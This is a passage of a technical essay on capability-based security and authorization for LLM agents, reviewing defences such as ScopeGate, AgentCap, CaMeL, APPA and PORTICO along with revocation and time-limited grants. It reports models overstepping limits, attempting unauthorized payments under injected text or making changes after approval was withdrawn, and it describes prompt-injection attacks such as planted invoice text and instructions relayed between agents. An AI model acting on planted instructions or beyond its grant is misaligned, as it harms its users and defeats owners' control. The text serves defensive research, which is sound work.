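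The assistant is still a confused deputy under the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), which doesn't depend on who supplied the reference.

Capabilities block attacks in which the attacker supplies the privileged reference, but they don't block every attack in which the deputy already holds that reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. At Tymshare, for instance, a customer with no access to the statistics file could still have distorted the statistics by compiling a program that used one language feature a million times. Rajani, Garg and Rezk established this limit of capabilities in a small formal language, according to *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026).

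The limit matters less for ordinary software, because a programmer decides in advance which reference serves which purpose. A model makes that choice each time based on text, some of which may come from an attacker.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a pessimistic view of this problem by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats them as commands. A model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

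David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He recommends safeguards outside the model that use fixed rules to limit its actions. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a model.

### The invoice at three widths

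The damage a confused model can do depends on which capabilities the assistant holds. The table shows the most that the firm with 80,000 dollars in the bank could lose under each of three grants, assuming the worst case of a model that follows any planted text.

| Grant | Theft by someone who isn't an approved supplier | Wrong payments to approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay anyone, up to 5,000 dollars in total | $5,000 | $5,000 (same limit) |
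| Pay any approved supplier | nothing | $80,000 |
| Pay this supplier 1,240 dollars once | nothing | $1,240 |

The 5,000-dollar limit has to cover all payments together. If it applied to each payment separately, sixteen payments would empty the account.

The list of approved suppliers keeps money away from outsiders but doesn't limit the amount. An honest supplier would probably return a mistaken payment, but a dishonest one could plant text to get itself overpaid and keep the money. An attacker who got his own account onto the list could take everything. Adding the 5,000-dollar limit to this grant would reduce the worst-case loss to that amount.

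Under the narrowest grant, the firm can lose the 1,240 dollars only if it shouldn't have paid the invoice, for example because the goods never arrived. Planted text could also stop the model from paying, and the firm might then owe a late fee.

The model is equally confused in all three cases. But with the narrowest grant, the owner has picked the supplier herself, so she provides the reference, as Hardy's customer did. A wider grant means she doesn't have to pick each time, but something else has to check the model's choice.

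### What agent frameworks check by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code, as of June 2026, of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools a model can call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", although it doesn't involve capabilities in Hardy's sense. None of the three checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed, so that check is left to the developer.

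LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. An attacker's account number would pass that check because it has the right form. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model wrote them. Developers can add approval steps to LangChain and LlamaIndex. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

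The gap matters because models do attempt such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60 percent of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19 percent. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which always attempted it, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. One author wrote all the attacks, so other attacks could produce a different ranking.

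Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and applies fixed rules to every call:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the payee's account, must have approved values.
3. A payment must not exceed a ceiling.
4. An action that needs protection against repetition must come with a key from trusted software, so that a retry doesn't count as a new action.
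5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The operator has to write these rules without using any model output, because planted text that can change a call could otherwise change the rules too.

The main demonstration used a scripted call to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain carried out the call on a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate refused it because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. In another test, the Latam-GPT model attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused each one.

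Because ScopeGate follows fixed rules, these tests are mainly useful for finding bugs. They revealed one in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in many programming languages. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls, but ten is too few to show that it rarely blocks them. A gate that blocked a quarter of harmless calls would still allow all ten about once in 18 such tests.

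In the invoice case, ScopeGate is equivalent to the grant for approved suppliers with a limit on each payment. It would stop a payment to the attacker but not one to Northgate, because its rules don't link an invoice to the supplier who sent it.

### AgentCap's token for each call

AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao that checks chains of delegation, also decides whether to allow each individual call. When the model proposes a call, it also declares a purpose, such as "pay_bill". A policy engine then checks seven conditions:

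- AgentCap hasn't suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
- The policy allows the declared purpose for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any permissions that this one requires.
- The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a short-lived token for this agent, session, action, resource and purpose. A gateway checks the token before it forwards the call to the tool.

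In the sample banking policy, a token to send money is narrow. It lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance. The policy protects the recipient but not the amount, so planted text could still change 1,240 dollars to 12,400. The declared purpose offers little protection, because a misled model would also declare "pay_bill".

The trust score could let an attacker block legitimate work. It starts at 0.8 by default, and one refused call lowers it to 0.56. The sample policy requires 0.8 for payments, so planted text that triggers a single refusal would also block legitimate payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal calls in a row to return to 0.8.

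Besides being tied to one agent and session, AgentCap's tokens differ from object capabilities in how they can be delegated and when the payee is chosen. Delegation can shorten a token's life or reduce the number of calls it allows, but it must keep the same action and resource, so an agent can't narrow access to a folder down to one file. The model specifies the payee before any token exists. An assistant with the payer object can't request a payment to anyone but that object's payee, but with AgentCap it can, and the policy has to block the request.

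Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many of the user's tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, AgentCap | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
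| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

On AgentDojo, AgentCap let fewer attacks through than Progent, which has the model generate its own policies while it runs. With GPT-4o, AgentCap also completed 74.9 percent of tasks under attack, compared with Progent's 59.6 percent. However, people wrote AgentCap's policies beforehand, using descriptions of the benchmark's tools and user tasks. They didn't change the policies after seeing results, but a firm can't list its users' future tasks in the same way.

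Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 45.6 to 5.1 percent is too large to be chance. The policies had gaps despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded through arguments that the policy didn't protect, or through values from fields not marked as untrusted. Other attacks only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

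GPT-5.4 also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it easier to mislead. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. They warn against treating this as immunity, since entrants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. The newest models may resist AgentDojo's attacks too easily for the benchmark to show what a defence adds.

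### Where an argument came from

Much of AgentCap's protection against prompt injection comes from checking provenance, the record of where a value came from. It rejects a protected argument if the value appears only in untrusted text. This blocks the attacker's account number, but because the owner only said "pay this invoice", the real supplier's number may also appear only in the mail. AgentCap would then block the legitimate payment unless the firm had marked its list of saved payees as trusted.

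Even with that list, AgentCap would let the payment to Northgate through, because Northgate's account number is trusted even though the attacker supplied the reason for choosing it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk distinguish two kinds of tracking. One follows only the values that go into a result. The other also follows conditions, so if a program pays Northgate only when an email contains a certain phrase, the payment counts as influenced by the email. A model may draw on anything in its context, so the second kind, applied strictly, would treat almost everything the model does after reading an untrusted email as influenced by it.

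Other systems avoid blocking everything by setting a different rule for each argument. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, which gives every argument a role, such as target, command or content. Text from a web page may fill the body of an email, which is content, but not the address, which is a target.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which uses only the user's request to determine which sources each argument should come from. It does this in a separate context that contains no outside text, then compares the expected sources with those used in the actual run. For the invoice, the expected sources could be the mail for the amount and the saved payees for the account number.

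A trusted source can still supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager. An outdated staff directory might list her previous manager, and a provenance check would accept the address because the directory is trusted. The paper's proposed system also checks each such argument against the user's request. That could catch the payment to Northgate as well, if the software correctly identified which supplier she meant.

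### Dangerous combinations

Two narrow permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and send mail can follow a planted instruction to mail those files to an attacker.

AgentCap lets a policy forbid such pairs of permissions and checks the policy for them before anyone uses it. Its sample customer service policy has eight permissions, which make 28 pairs. The policy forbids six of these, and the check found no allowed pair that combined reading sensitive data with contacting someone outside. It also found that two rules conflicted by mistake, so no agent could ever delete a customer record.

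Some risks arise only when an agent has three things at once, such as private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages. AgentCap turns a ban on combining three groups of permissions into bans on combining any two of them. Under these bans, an agent couldn't read a stranger's email and reply to it, even if it had no private data.

Limiting the capabilities an agent holds at any one moment also isn't enough, because a file's contents stay in the model's context after its permission to read the file expires. Designers therefore either keep private data and the means to send it in separate parts of the agent, or track the data itself.

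### Splitting the agent into parts

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The supplier can't make payments from the firm's account, so a model that has read the supplier's mail shouldn't be able to either. This is stricter than the proposal in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) to limit an agent to actions that everyone in its chain of delegation may take. In the invoice example, the chain contains only the owner, who may pay anyone, and her assistant, so the supplier's permissions wouldn't limit the agent.

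Under David C's rule, the firm needs a reader that holds a reference to the mail but can't pay, and a separate payer that holds the payment reference but never receives the mail. The payer receives only a form in which the reader has entered the invoice number, the amount and the due date. Planted text can still mislead the reader into entering a wrong amount, but the form has no field for a new bank account.

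CaMeL divides an agent similarly. One model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside text, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the outside text when the program runs. Planted text can't add a step to the program, but it can change a value the program uses. If the program pays whatever account is listed on an invoice, CaMeL needs a further rule to stop a payment to a planted account.

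Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its message to a third agent, which treats the whole message as instructions from its user. The third agent sends the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

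Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data in messages between agents, and the software refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents turned data into instructions as it passed between agents.

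CaMeL's main drawback is that it has to plan before it sees the data. On another benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drops were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Agents often failed because the task turned out to need a step that the plan didn't include.

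### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to data and applies the label's limits wherever the data goes. In APPA, a system by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a label (R, t) contains the set R of people who may receive the data and a trust level t. When an agent with this label reads something labelled (R′, t′), its new label is

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

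The agent may then share its data only with people in both sets, and it takes the lower trust level. The table shows an example in which an assistant reads a salary file and then the supplier's mail.

| Step | Who may receive the assistant's data | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | owner, accountant, supplier | trusted |
| Reads the salary file | owner, accountant | trusted |
| Reads the supplier's mail | owner, accountant | suspicious |

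The assistant now can't write to the supplier, because the message might reveal salaries. It also can't make a payment if payments require a trusted label. Both limits hold however confused the model is.

APPA checks the label that a call would produce as well as the agent's current label. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The agent has no confidential data before the call, so checking only the current label would let the email go out.

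Labels can only become stricter, so one suspicious email could prevent the agent from paying anyone for the rest of the session. APPA avoids this by letting the agent start a temporary copy of itself to read the mail. The copy starts with the agent's current label, since a clean label would let it pass on private data that the agent had already read. The copy returns its answer in a fixed format, and the software then discards the copy and everything it read. APPA can also let a person, a fixed rule or another model approve one specific call that the label would otherwise block.

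The form limits what the copy can return but doesn't ensure that the answer is true. If the form accepts any amount up to 20,000 dollars, a misled copy can report 12,400. The firm has to decide whether to trust the answer. If it trusts a false one, a payment reference limited to 1,240 dollars would protect it.

Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 test runs with APPA, which completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Without enforcement, attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5 percent of runs on their own office-work benchmark. When they removed the temporary copies from one agent, it still stopped every attack, but its completion rate on that benchmark fell from 88 to 56.5 percent. The runs repeat only 44 task designs, and the researchers wrote the policies, so the result is weak evidence of how APPA would perform with a policy that contains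 mistakes.

### The decision to act

Even when the payee and amount are correct, planted text can influence whether a payment happens or how often. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore requires separate authority for each protected argument, for the effect of the call and for making the call at all. All three must refer to exactly the same action, and the permission to make the call works only once.

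For example, if an error log names the file that failed, trusted code can check that name and release it for use as a file path. The release doesn't let text from the log choose a tool or mark a change as approved. If the agent writes a patch, a separate check covers what the patch would change. The agent can still quote the log in a comment, but any later agent that reads the comment has to treat it as untrusted.

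Santos-Grueiro designed 20 attacks to show what each check contributes. Capabilities limited to particular arguments stopped 10 of them. The other 10 succeeded because nothing controlled whether or how often a call could happen. An approximation of provenance checks like PACT's stopped 12, and the full system stopped all 20. Because the attacks were constructed for this purpose, these numbers don't predict results against real attackers, but they support building a limit on repeated use into a payment reference, as the payer object does.

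The full system also completed only 231 of 400 coding tasks safely. In 73 cases the software couldn't interpret the model's output, in 61 it found no authorization for the effect, and in 35 it carried out an authorized action that didn't solve the task. It carried out no unauthorized actions. The policies took considerable work too. The first review covered 24 kinds of action with 149 arguments and found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including descriptions that were too broad and arguments whose effects nobody had marked.

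## Taking authority back: revocation and time limits

A payment object with a spending limit stops working once the agent has spent the money. The owner may want to stop it sooner, for instance if she learns that someone tampered with her mail. An old objection to capabilities is that she can't. Miller and colleagues quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in a 2001 paper that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

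The objection is partly correct. Once a program holds a reference to an object, it needs nothing else to use that object, and nobody else can take the reference away, not even the object's creator. With an access-control list, the owner can revoke a program's access by deleting its entry.

But the owner can choose what the reference leads to. She can give the assistant a small object that passes requests on to the payment object until she tells it to stop. Miller and colleagues think people overlook this option because they picture capabilities as keys. A key opens a door, and a door can't hold keys of its own, so the comparison leaves out objects that receive one request and make another.

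### A forwarder with an off switch

Programmers call such a forwarder a caretaker. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give a version in the language E and credit the design to Redell, who described it in 1974. With an explicit error added, it looks like this:

```
def makeCaretaker(var target) {
    def caretaker {
        match [verb, args] {
            if (target == null) { throw("revoked") }
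            return E.call(target, verb, args)
        }
    }
    def revoker {
        to revoke() { target := null }
    }
    return [caretaker, revoker]
}
```

The caretaker passes on any request, whatever its name, and the revoker clears the variable that both objects share. Suppose the owner has a payer that can send the supplier up to 5,000 dollars in total. She calls makeCaretaker(payer), gives the caretaker to the assistant's software and keeps the revoker. A payment then works as follows:

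1. The assistant's software calls pay(1240) on the caretaker.
2. The caretaker has no operation called "pay", so its match clause receives the name "pay" and the amount.
3. The variable target still holds the payer, so the caretaker calls pay(1240) on it. The bank sends the money, and 3,760 dollars of the limit remain.

The owner then calls revoke(), which sets target to null. When the assistant's software calls pay(900), the match clause receives the request as before, but target is now null, so it reports an error. The assistant still holds its reference to the caretaker, but can't pay anyone with it. The owner can still use the payer herself.

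Revocation also cuts off anyone the assistant passed the caretaker to, since they never had the payer either. Organizations may not want this. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Access control use cases* argues that a firm that fires someone usually wants to end that person's access, not everything that followed from it. To end only that person's access, the firm would have to give each recipient a separate caretaker that doesn't depend on the fired employee's.

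Caretakers can also hide who has access. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. For the payer, the list would show the caretaker but not the assistant. Miller and Shapiro correctly reply that such a list leaves out what programs do with their permissions, but the officer still needs the assistant's name. The owner's software should therefore record who received each caretaker.

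Caretakers have run in practice. The CAP-III system implemented Redell's method, and two later capability systems, KeyKOS and EROS, cached the result of following a chain of forwarders so that long chains wouldn't slow them down. These systems are a partial answer to the security researcher Peter Gutmann, who complained in a 2015 mailing-list reply to Miller and colleagues that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths, whether or not the solutions work in practice.

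### When an object returns other objects

Miller and Shapiro note that their caretaker works only if the object behind it never gives users direct access to itself. A folder can easily break this rule. Suppose the owner gives the assistant a caretaker for her invoices folder, and the assistant calls open("march.txt"). The caretaker forwards the call, and the folder returns a direct reference to the file. After the owner revokes access to the folder, the assistant can't open more files, but it can still read the March invoice and any later changes to it. If files also have an operation that returns their folder, the assistant can use the March file to get direct access to the folder.

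A membrane prevents this by putting a forwarder around every reference that passes through it. All the forwarders share one switch:

1. The assistant calls open("march.txt") on the wrapped folder. The membrane checks the switch and passes the request to the real folder.
2. The folder returns the real file. The membrane makes a forwarder for the file and gives the assistant only the forwarder.
3. The assistant asks the wrapped file for its folder. The real file returns the real folder, and the membrane wraps that too.
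4. The owner turns off the switch, and the wrapped folder and the wrapped file both stop working.

The membrane also has to wrap references that the assistant passes to the folder. Suppose the assistant gives the folder an object to call whenever a file changes. If the folder called that object directly with the changed file, the assistant would receive an unwrapped reference to the file. Wrapping the object routes the call through the membrane, which wraps the file before the assistant receives it. When the assistant passes a wrapped file back, for example to have it deleted, the membrane removes the wrapper so that the folder recognises its own file.

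An agent's host can do much the same with its private table of references. It records which grant each entry came from, including entries for files the agent got from a folder, and deletes all of a grant's entries when that grant ends. If the agent has passed any of those references to other agents, the host must also delete the entries for them in those agents' tables.

### Four ways to end a grant

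Suppose an agent works through a firm's invoices for six hours. The owner could limit its access with an expiry time, a maximum number of uses, a revocation list that the service checks, or a forwarder.

| Method | What ends the grant | If a connection fails | If the work isn't finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | the clock | the grant still ends on time, but not sooner | the agent needs a new grant |
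| Use count | the last permitted use | two servers that can't share a count may each accept the same use | retries may use up the count |
| Revocation list | the owner adds the grant to the list | the service must refuse all requests or trust an old list | the agent stops once the service has the new list |
| Forwarder | the owner switches it off | the agent can't use a forwarder it can't reach, and the owner can't switch one off | the next call fails |

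A service with a correct clock can enforce an expiry time without contacting anyone, which is one reason signed tokens often carry one. But if the owner changes her mind at a random moment and has no other way to revoke access, a 15-minute token remains valid for another 7.5 minutes on average, and a six-hour token for another three hours. Using 15-minute tokens reduces the delay, but the agent needs 24 of them for six hours of work and has to stop if it can't reach the issuer for the next one.

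A time limit can also be too short for the software to meet. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports a test in which sixteen workers at a time obtained single-use grants from one service and used them at another. With a limit of 100 milliseconds and all the workers in one process, almost none succeeded, because the client typically took 342 milliseconds to use a grant. On cloud machines, with a separate process for each worker, more than 95 percent succeeded when the workers worked on different targets. A language model can take many seconds to choose its next step, so trusted software should request a short-lived grant only after the model decides.

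A forwarder combined with an expiry time is probably the best choice for the six-hour agent. The owner can normally stop the agent at once, and the expiry time limits the damage if she can't reach the forwarder. This doesn't require a language like E. In *Comparing capability systems*, a discussion between Karp and Miller (2026), Karp notes that any capability system can use caretakers.

None of these methods accounts for how much of the work is done. If an agent is renaming a function in 40 files and loses access after the 25th, it leaves a program that doesn't run. A longer grant avoids this, but the agent then keeps its access after it has finished.

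### Ending a grant with its subtask

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, ties temporary access to the work itself. PORTICO, the paper's reference monitor for coding agents, follows a written task contract. The contract lists what the agent has at the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what it may never do. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second:

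1. The agent starts with handles for the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract rules them out.
3. It requests the second file, which the contract allows. PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it, which the agent can use from its next step.
4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass. PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's list of options and marks them as invalid.
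5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

A grant can end only through a trusted event, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself ran, a new workflow phase or a person's decision. The model can't end or extend a grant by writing that it has finished a subtask. To get access again, it needs a new grant, which also depends on a trusted event.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. The table shows how many attempts to use a handle succeeded after its subtask had ended.

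| Attempt after the subtask ended | PORTICO | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing to a file, in a prepared sequence of calls | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Changing files or git settings, or using the network, in a scripted agent run | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same three kinds of action, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the ten runs of the first test, both systems completed every task and stayed within its scope, so revocation did not hinder the work there. Because the two systems differ only in whether they revoke, a perfect split between them was almost inevitable. That split confirms that PORTICO works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often leftover access causes harm in real projects. The tests are also very small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples.

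Removing old options from the model's view may not matter much. A third version showed the model a broad range of actions but checked handles in the same way, and it also blocked every forbidden action. On one set of tasks, the model made 84 forbidden attempts with this version and 67 with PORTICO, but on another set it made 39 with this version and 48 with PORTICO.

Agents completed fewer tasks with narrow, temporary grants in some of the larger tests. In 185 runs of 37 coding tasks, agents finished 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools and paths, although with the fixed list they went outside the task's scope in 8 percent of runs. On real Python projects such as Flask, every system completed all 14 tasks in the main test. In a supplementary test with several model setups, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases and the version without revocation succeeded in all 42.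 Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended grants too early or offered no trusted way to renew them, and to models that didn't request a new grant.

These results depend on the contract being correct. In the main tests, the contract both set PORTICO's rules and defined what counted as a violation, so PORTICO's score of zero violations is weak evidence of safety. The tests with old handles used separate scoring files that PORTICO couldn't read. PORTICO also enforces a contract's mistakes. When a contract left out the second file, PORTICO blocked legitimate work, and when a contract wrongly allowed the packaging notes, the agent could read them.

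### Between the check and the effect

PORTICO handles one request at a time. If a system handles several at once, a call can pass the check and still be running when its grant ends. Suppose the bank confirms at 10:00:00 that the assistant may pay, the owner revokes the grant at 10:00:01, and the bank sends the money at 10:00:02. The payment is unauthorized, even though the check was correct when the bank made it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

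*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. The service checks the grant and makes the change permanent in one indivisible step, so a revocation can't fall between the two. It also checks that the grant covers this exact action and that the facts the approval was based on are still true.

A single approval has to pass every check. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of an order and approval 4 covers version 8, the current version. The owner has revoked approval 4 but not approval 3. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, even though no live approval covers version 8.

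If one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payments, a single step can't cover both. The approval service then issues a reservation for one exact payment, and the bank uses it up as it pays. A reservation can outlast the approval it came from. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the bank can use it until at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. To revoke a reservation immediately, the services would need a way to cancel it or to coordinate each payment.

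Checking an approval again just before sending a request doesn't help if the approval lapses after the check. In one test, an extra check by the client stopped all 15 changes whose approval the owner had already replaced, but all 15 changes whose approval lapsed just after the check went through. The reservation system stopped both groups. Its first check caught the replaced approvals, and the approval service refused to issue a reservation when an approval lapsed after that check. No approval lapsed after a reservation had been issued, so the test doesn't cover revocation while a reservation is live.

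Agents can't be relied on to notice when they lose authority. In another study, five models worked on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while it was still approved and the conditions behind the approval still held. Partway through, either the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table shows how many runs completed the task but made the change without authorization, using services that didn't check for it.

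| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, agents could not discover that an approval had been withdrawn, so the first column partly measures missing information. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol consulted it after the approval changed in 34 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Notices worked better, except when they came too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

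An agent's work can still be useful when it is refused permission at the last moment. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after the owner had silently revoked permission. All 12 runs without a check of the grant published to the live system. None of the 12 runs with the check did, and in 11 of them the agent published to a staging area for which it had separate permission, as its instructions advised.

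The paper lists 17 security advisories for related flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Thirteen of them are for OpenClaw. In five of the 17, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

### What revocation can't undo

If the assistant reads the salary file at ten and the owner revokes access at eleven, the salaries are still in the model's context. A membrane doesn't help, because text crosses it as plain data. Santos-Grueiro likewise points out that PORTICO changes which actions the model can take but doesn't remove information from its context.

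The host can discard the context and any notes the agent saved, but it can't recall copies that have left the computer. The company that runs the model may have logged the text, and a recipient may have forwarded an email. Commit-time authorization doesn't cover information the agent has already disclosed either. The owner can change a password after it has been disclosed, but she has no similar remedy for a salary.

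Revoking access also does not undo changes the agent has already made. Reversing a payment requires a separate refund, which the recipient may refuse. Some changes can give an attacker new access, such as a rule that forwards the owner's mail to an outside address, or a git hook that runs the next time a developer commits. The owner has to find and remove these separately, so she needs a record of what the agent did with each grant.

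## Who decides what an agent receives

PORTICO can end a grant on time, but which files it grants depends entirely on the task contract. In the invoice example, the payment object is safe because the owner picked the right supplier. Somebody has to make a choice like this for every grant, and if that is always the user, capabilities may only move the consent prompt earlier.

Granting access at the start of a task can be worse than approving each action at the time, because the user has to guess what the agent will need. A prompt before a payment at least shows her the actual account number. If her grant is too narrow, the agent stops and asks her again, and if she makes it too broad to avoid this, she is close to ambient authority again. Many Claude Code users have already granted access this broadly by allowing any Python command.

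### The powerbox

For ordinary programs, capability designers solved much of this problem with the powerbox, a trusted file chooser that gives a program access to a file when the user selects it. Morningstar's alternative version of Word, which receives only the document the user picks, would work this way. The user has to choose a file anyway, so granting access takes no extra click.

Her choice also contains information that a yes-or-no answer doesn't. To pick the March invoice from a list, she has to think about which file she wants, whereas she can click "Allow" without reading anything.

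Several systems have worked this way. CapDesk, a prototype desktop written in the language E in the early 2000s, started each program with little more than its own window. When the user double-clicked a document, CapDesk started an editor with a reference to that document, and the powerbox supplied references to any other documents.

HP's research laboratory then built Polaris for Windows XP, where it had to work with existing programs such as Excel. Polaris ran each protected program under a separate, restricted Windows account. When the user opened a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a place the restricted account could reach and copied her changes back. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that file but not the rest of her documents.

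Sandstorm, a platform for running web applications on one's own server, extended the idea beyond files. It kept each document in its own sandbox. An application that needed a calendar, for example, could request one, and Sandstorm would show the user her calendars and connect the application to the one she picked.

File choosers in current systems do part of this. On a Mac, a sandboxed app gets access to a file outside its sandbox when the user picks the file in a window that the system draws. Apple also calls this mechanism Powerbox. Linux has a similar chooser for Flatpak apps. Android's photo picker gives an app only the photos the user selects, and a website's upload button gives the site only the selected file. Most users probably don't think of these choosers as security features.

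### Buttons that grant access

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the file chooser's principle to cameras, location and other resources. They objected that prompts seem unnecessary when the user already intends to grant access, and so teach her to ignore them. Their alternative is the access control gadget, a button that the system supplies and an app places in its own window. When the user clicks the camera button, the app gets one photo.

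The click has to be genuine, so the system protects the button in several ways:

- The app can't draw on the button or cover it.
- The button becomes active only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. This stops an app from making it appear just as the user is about to click there.
- Only input from a physical device, such as a mouse or touchscreen, counts as a click. An app can't generate one.

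To take a single photo, the app never gets access to the camera. A trusted program takes the picture when the user clicks and gives it to the app, so the app has no permission to reuse later. Other gadgets grant access for a session, such as a video recording, or on a schedule. The design also allows permanent access, which an app can use when the user isn't doing anything. Roesner and colleagues suggest making permanent access harder to get.

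"User-Driven Access Control" describes a prototype that added about 2,500 lines of code to ServiceOS, a research system. In the paper's survey of popular Android apps, only 5 percent needed permanent access to user-owned resources such as the camera. The paper also reports two user studies, with 139 and 186 people, in which its design matched people's expectations better than the systems of the time. For example, people expected the clipboard's contents to stay private until they pasted them, but phones let any app read them.

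### Goals instead of objects

Each click a user makes while editing a photo can grant access to something, but a user who delegates a task to an agent types a goal and may then leave. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that apps may not need separate permission dialogs for resources they use mostly in response to the user, but that background use needs its own authorization. Most of an agent's work is background use, so we probably can't infer much about agents from the 5 percent figure for Android apps.

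Agents also find out what they need as they work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. Neither the request nor the subject line reveals that the agent will have to read the user's other emails and post on Slack. The user could select Alice's email at the start, but couldn't select the other resources until the agent had opened that email.

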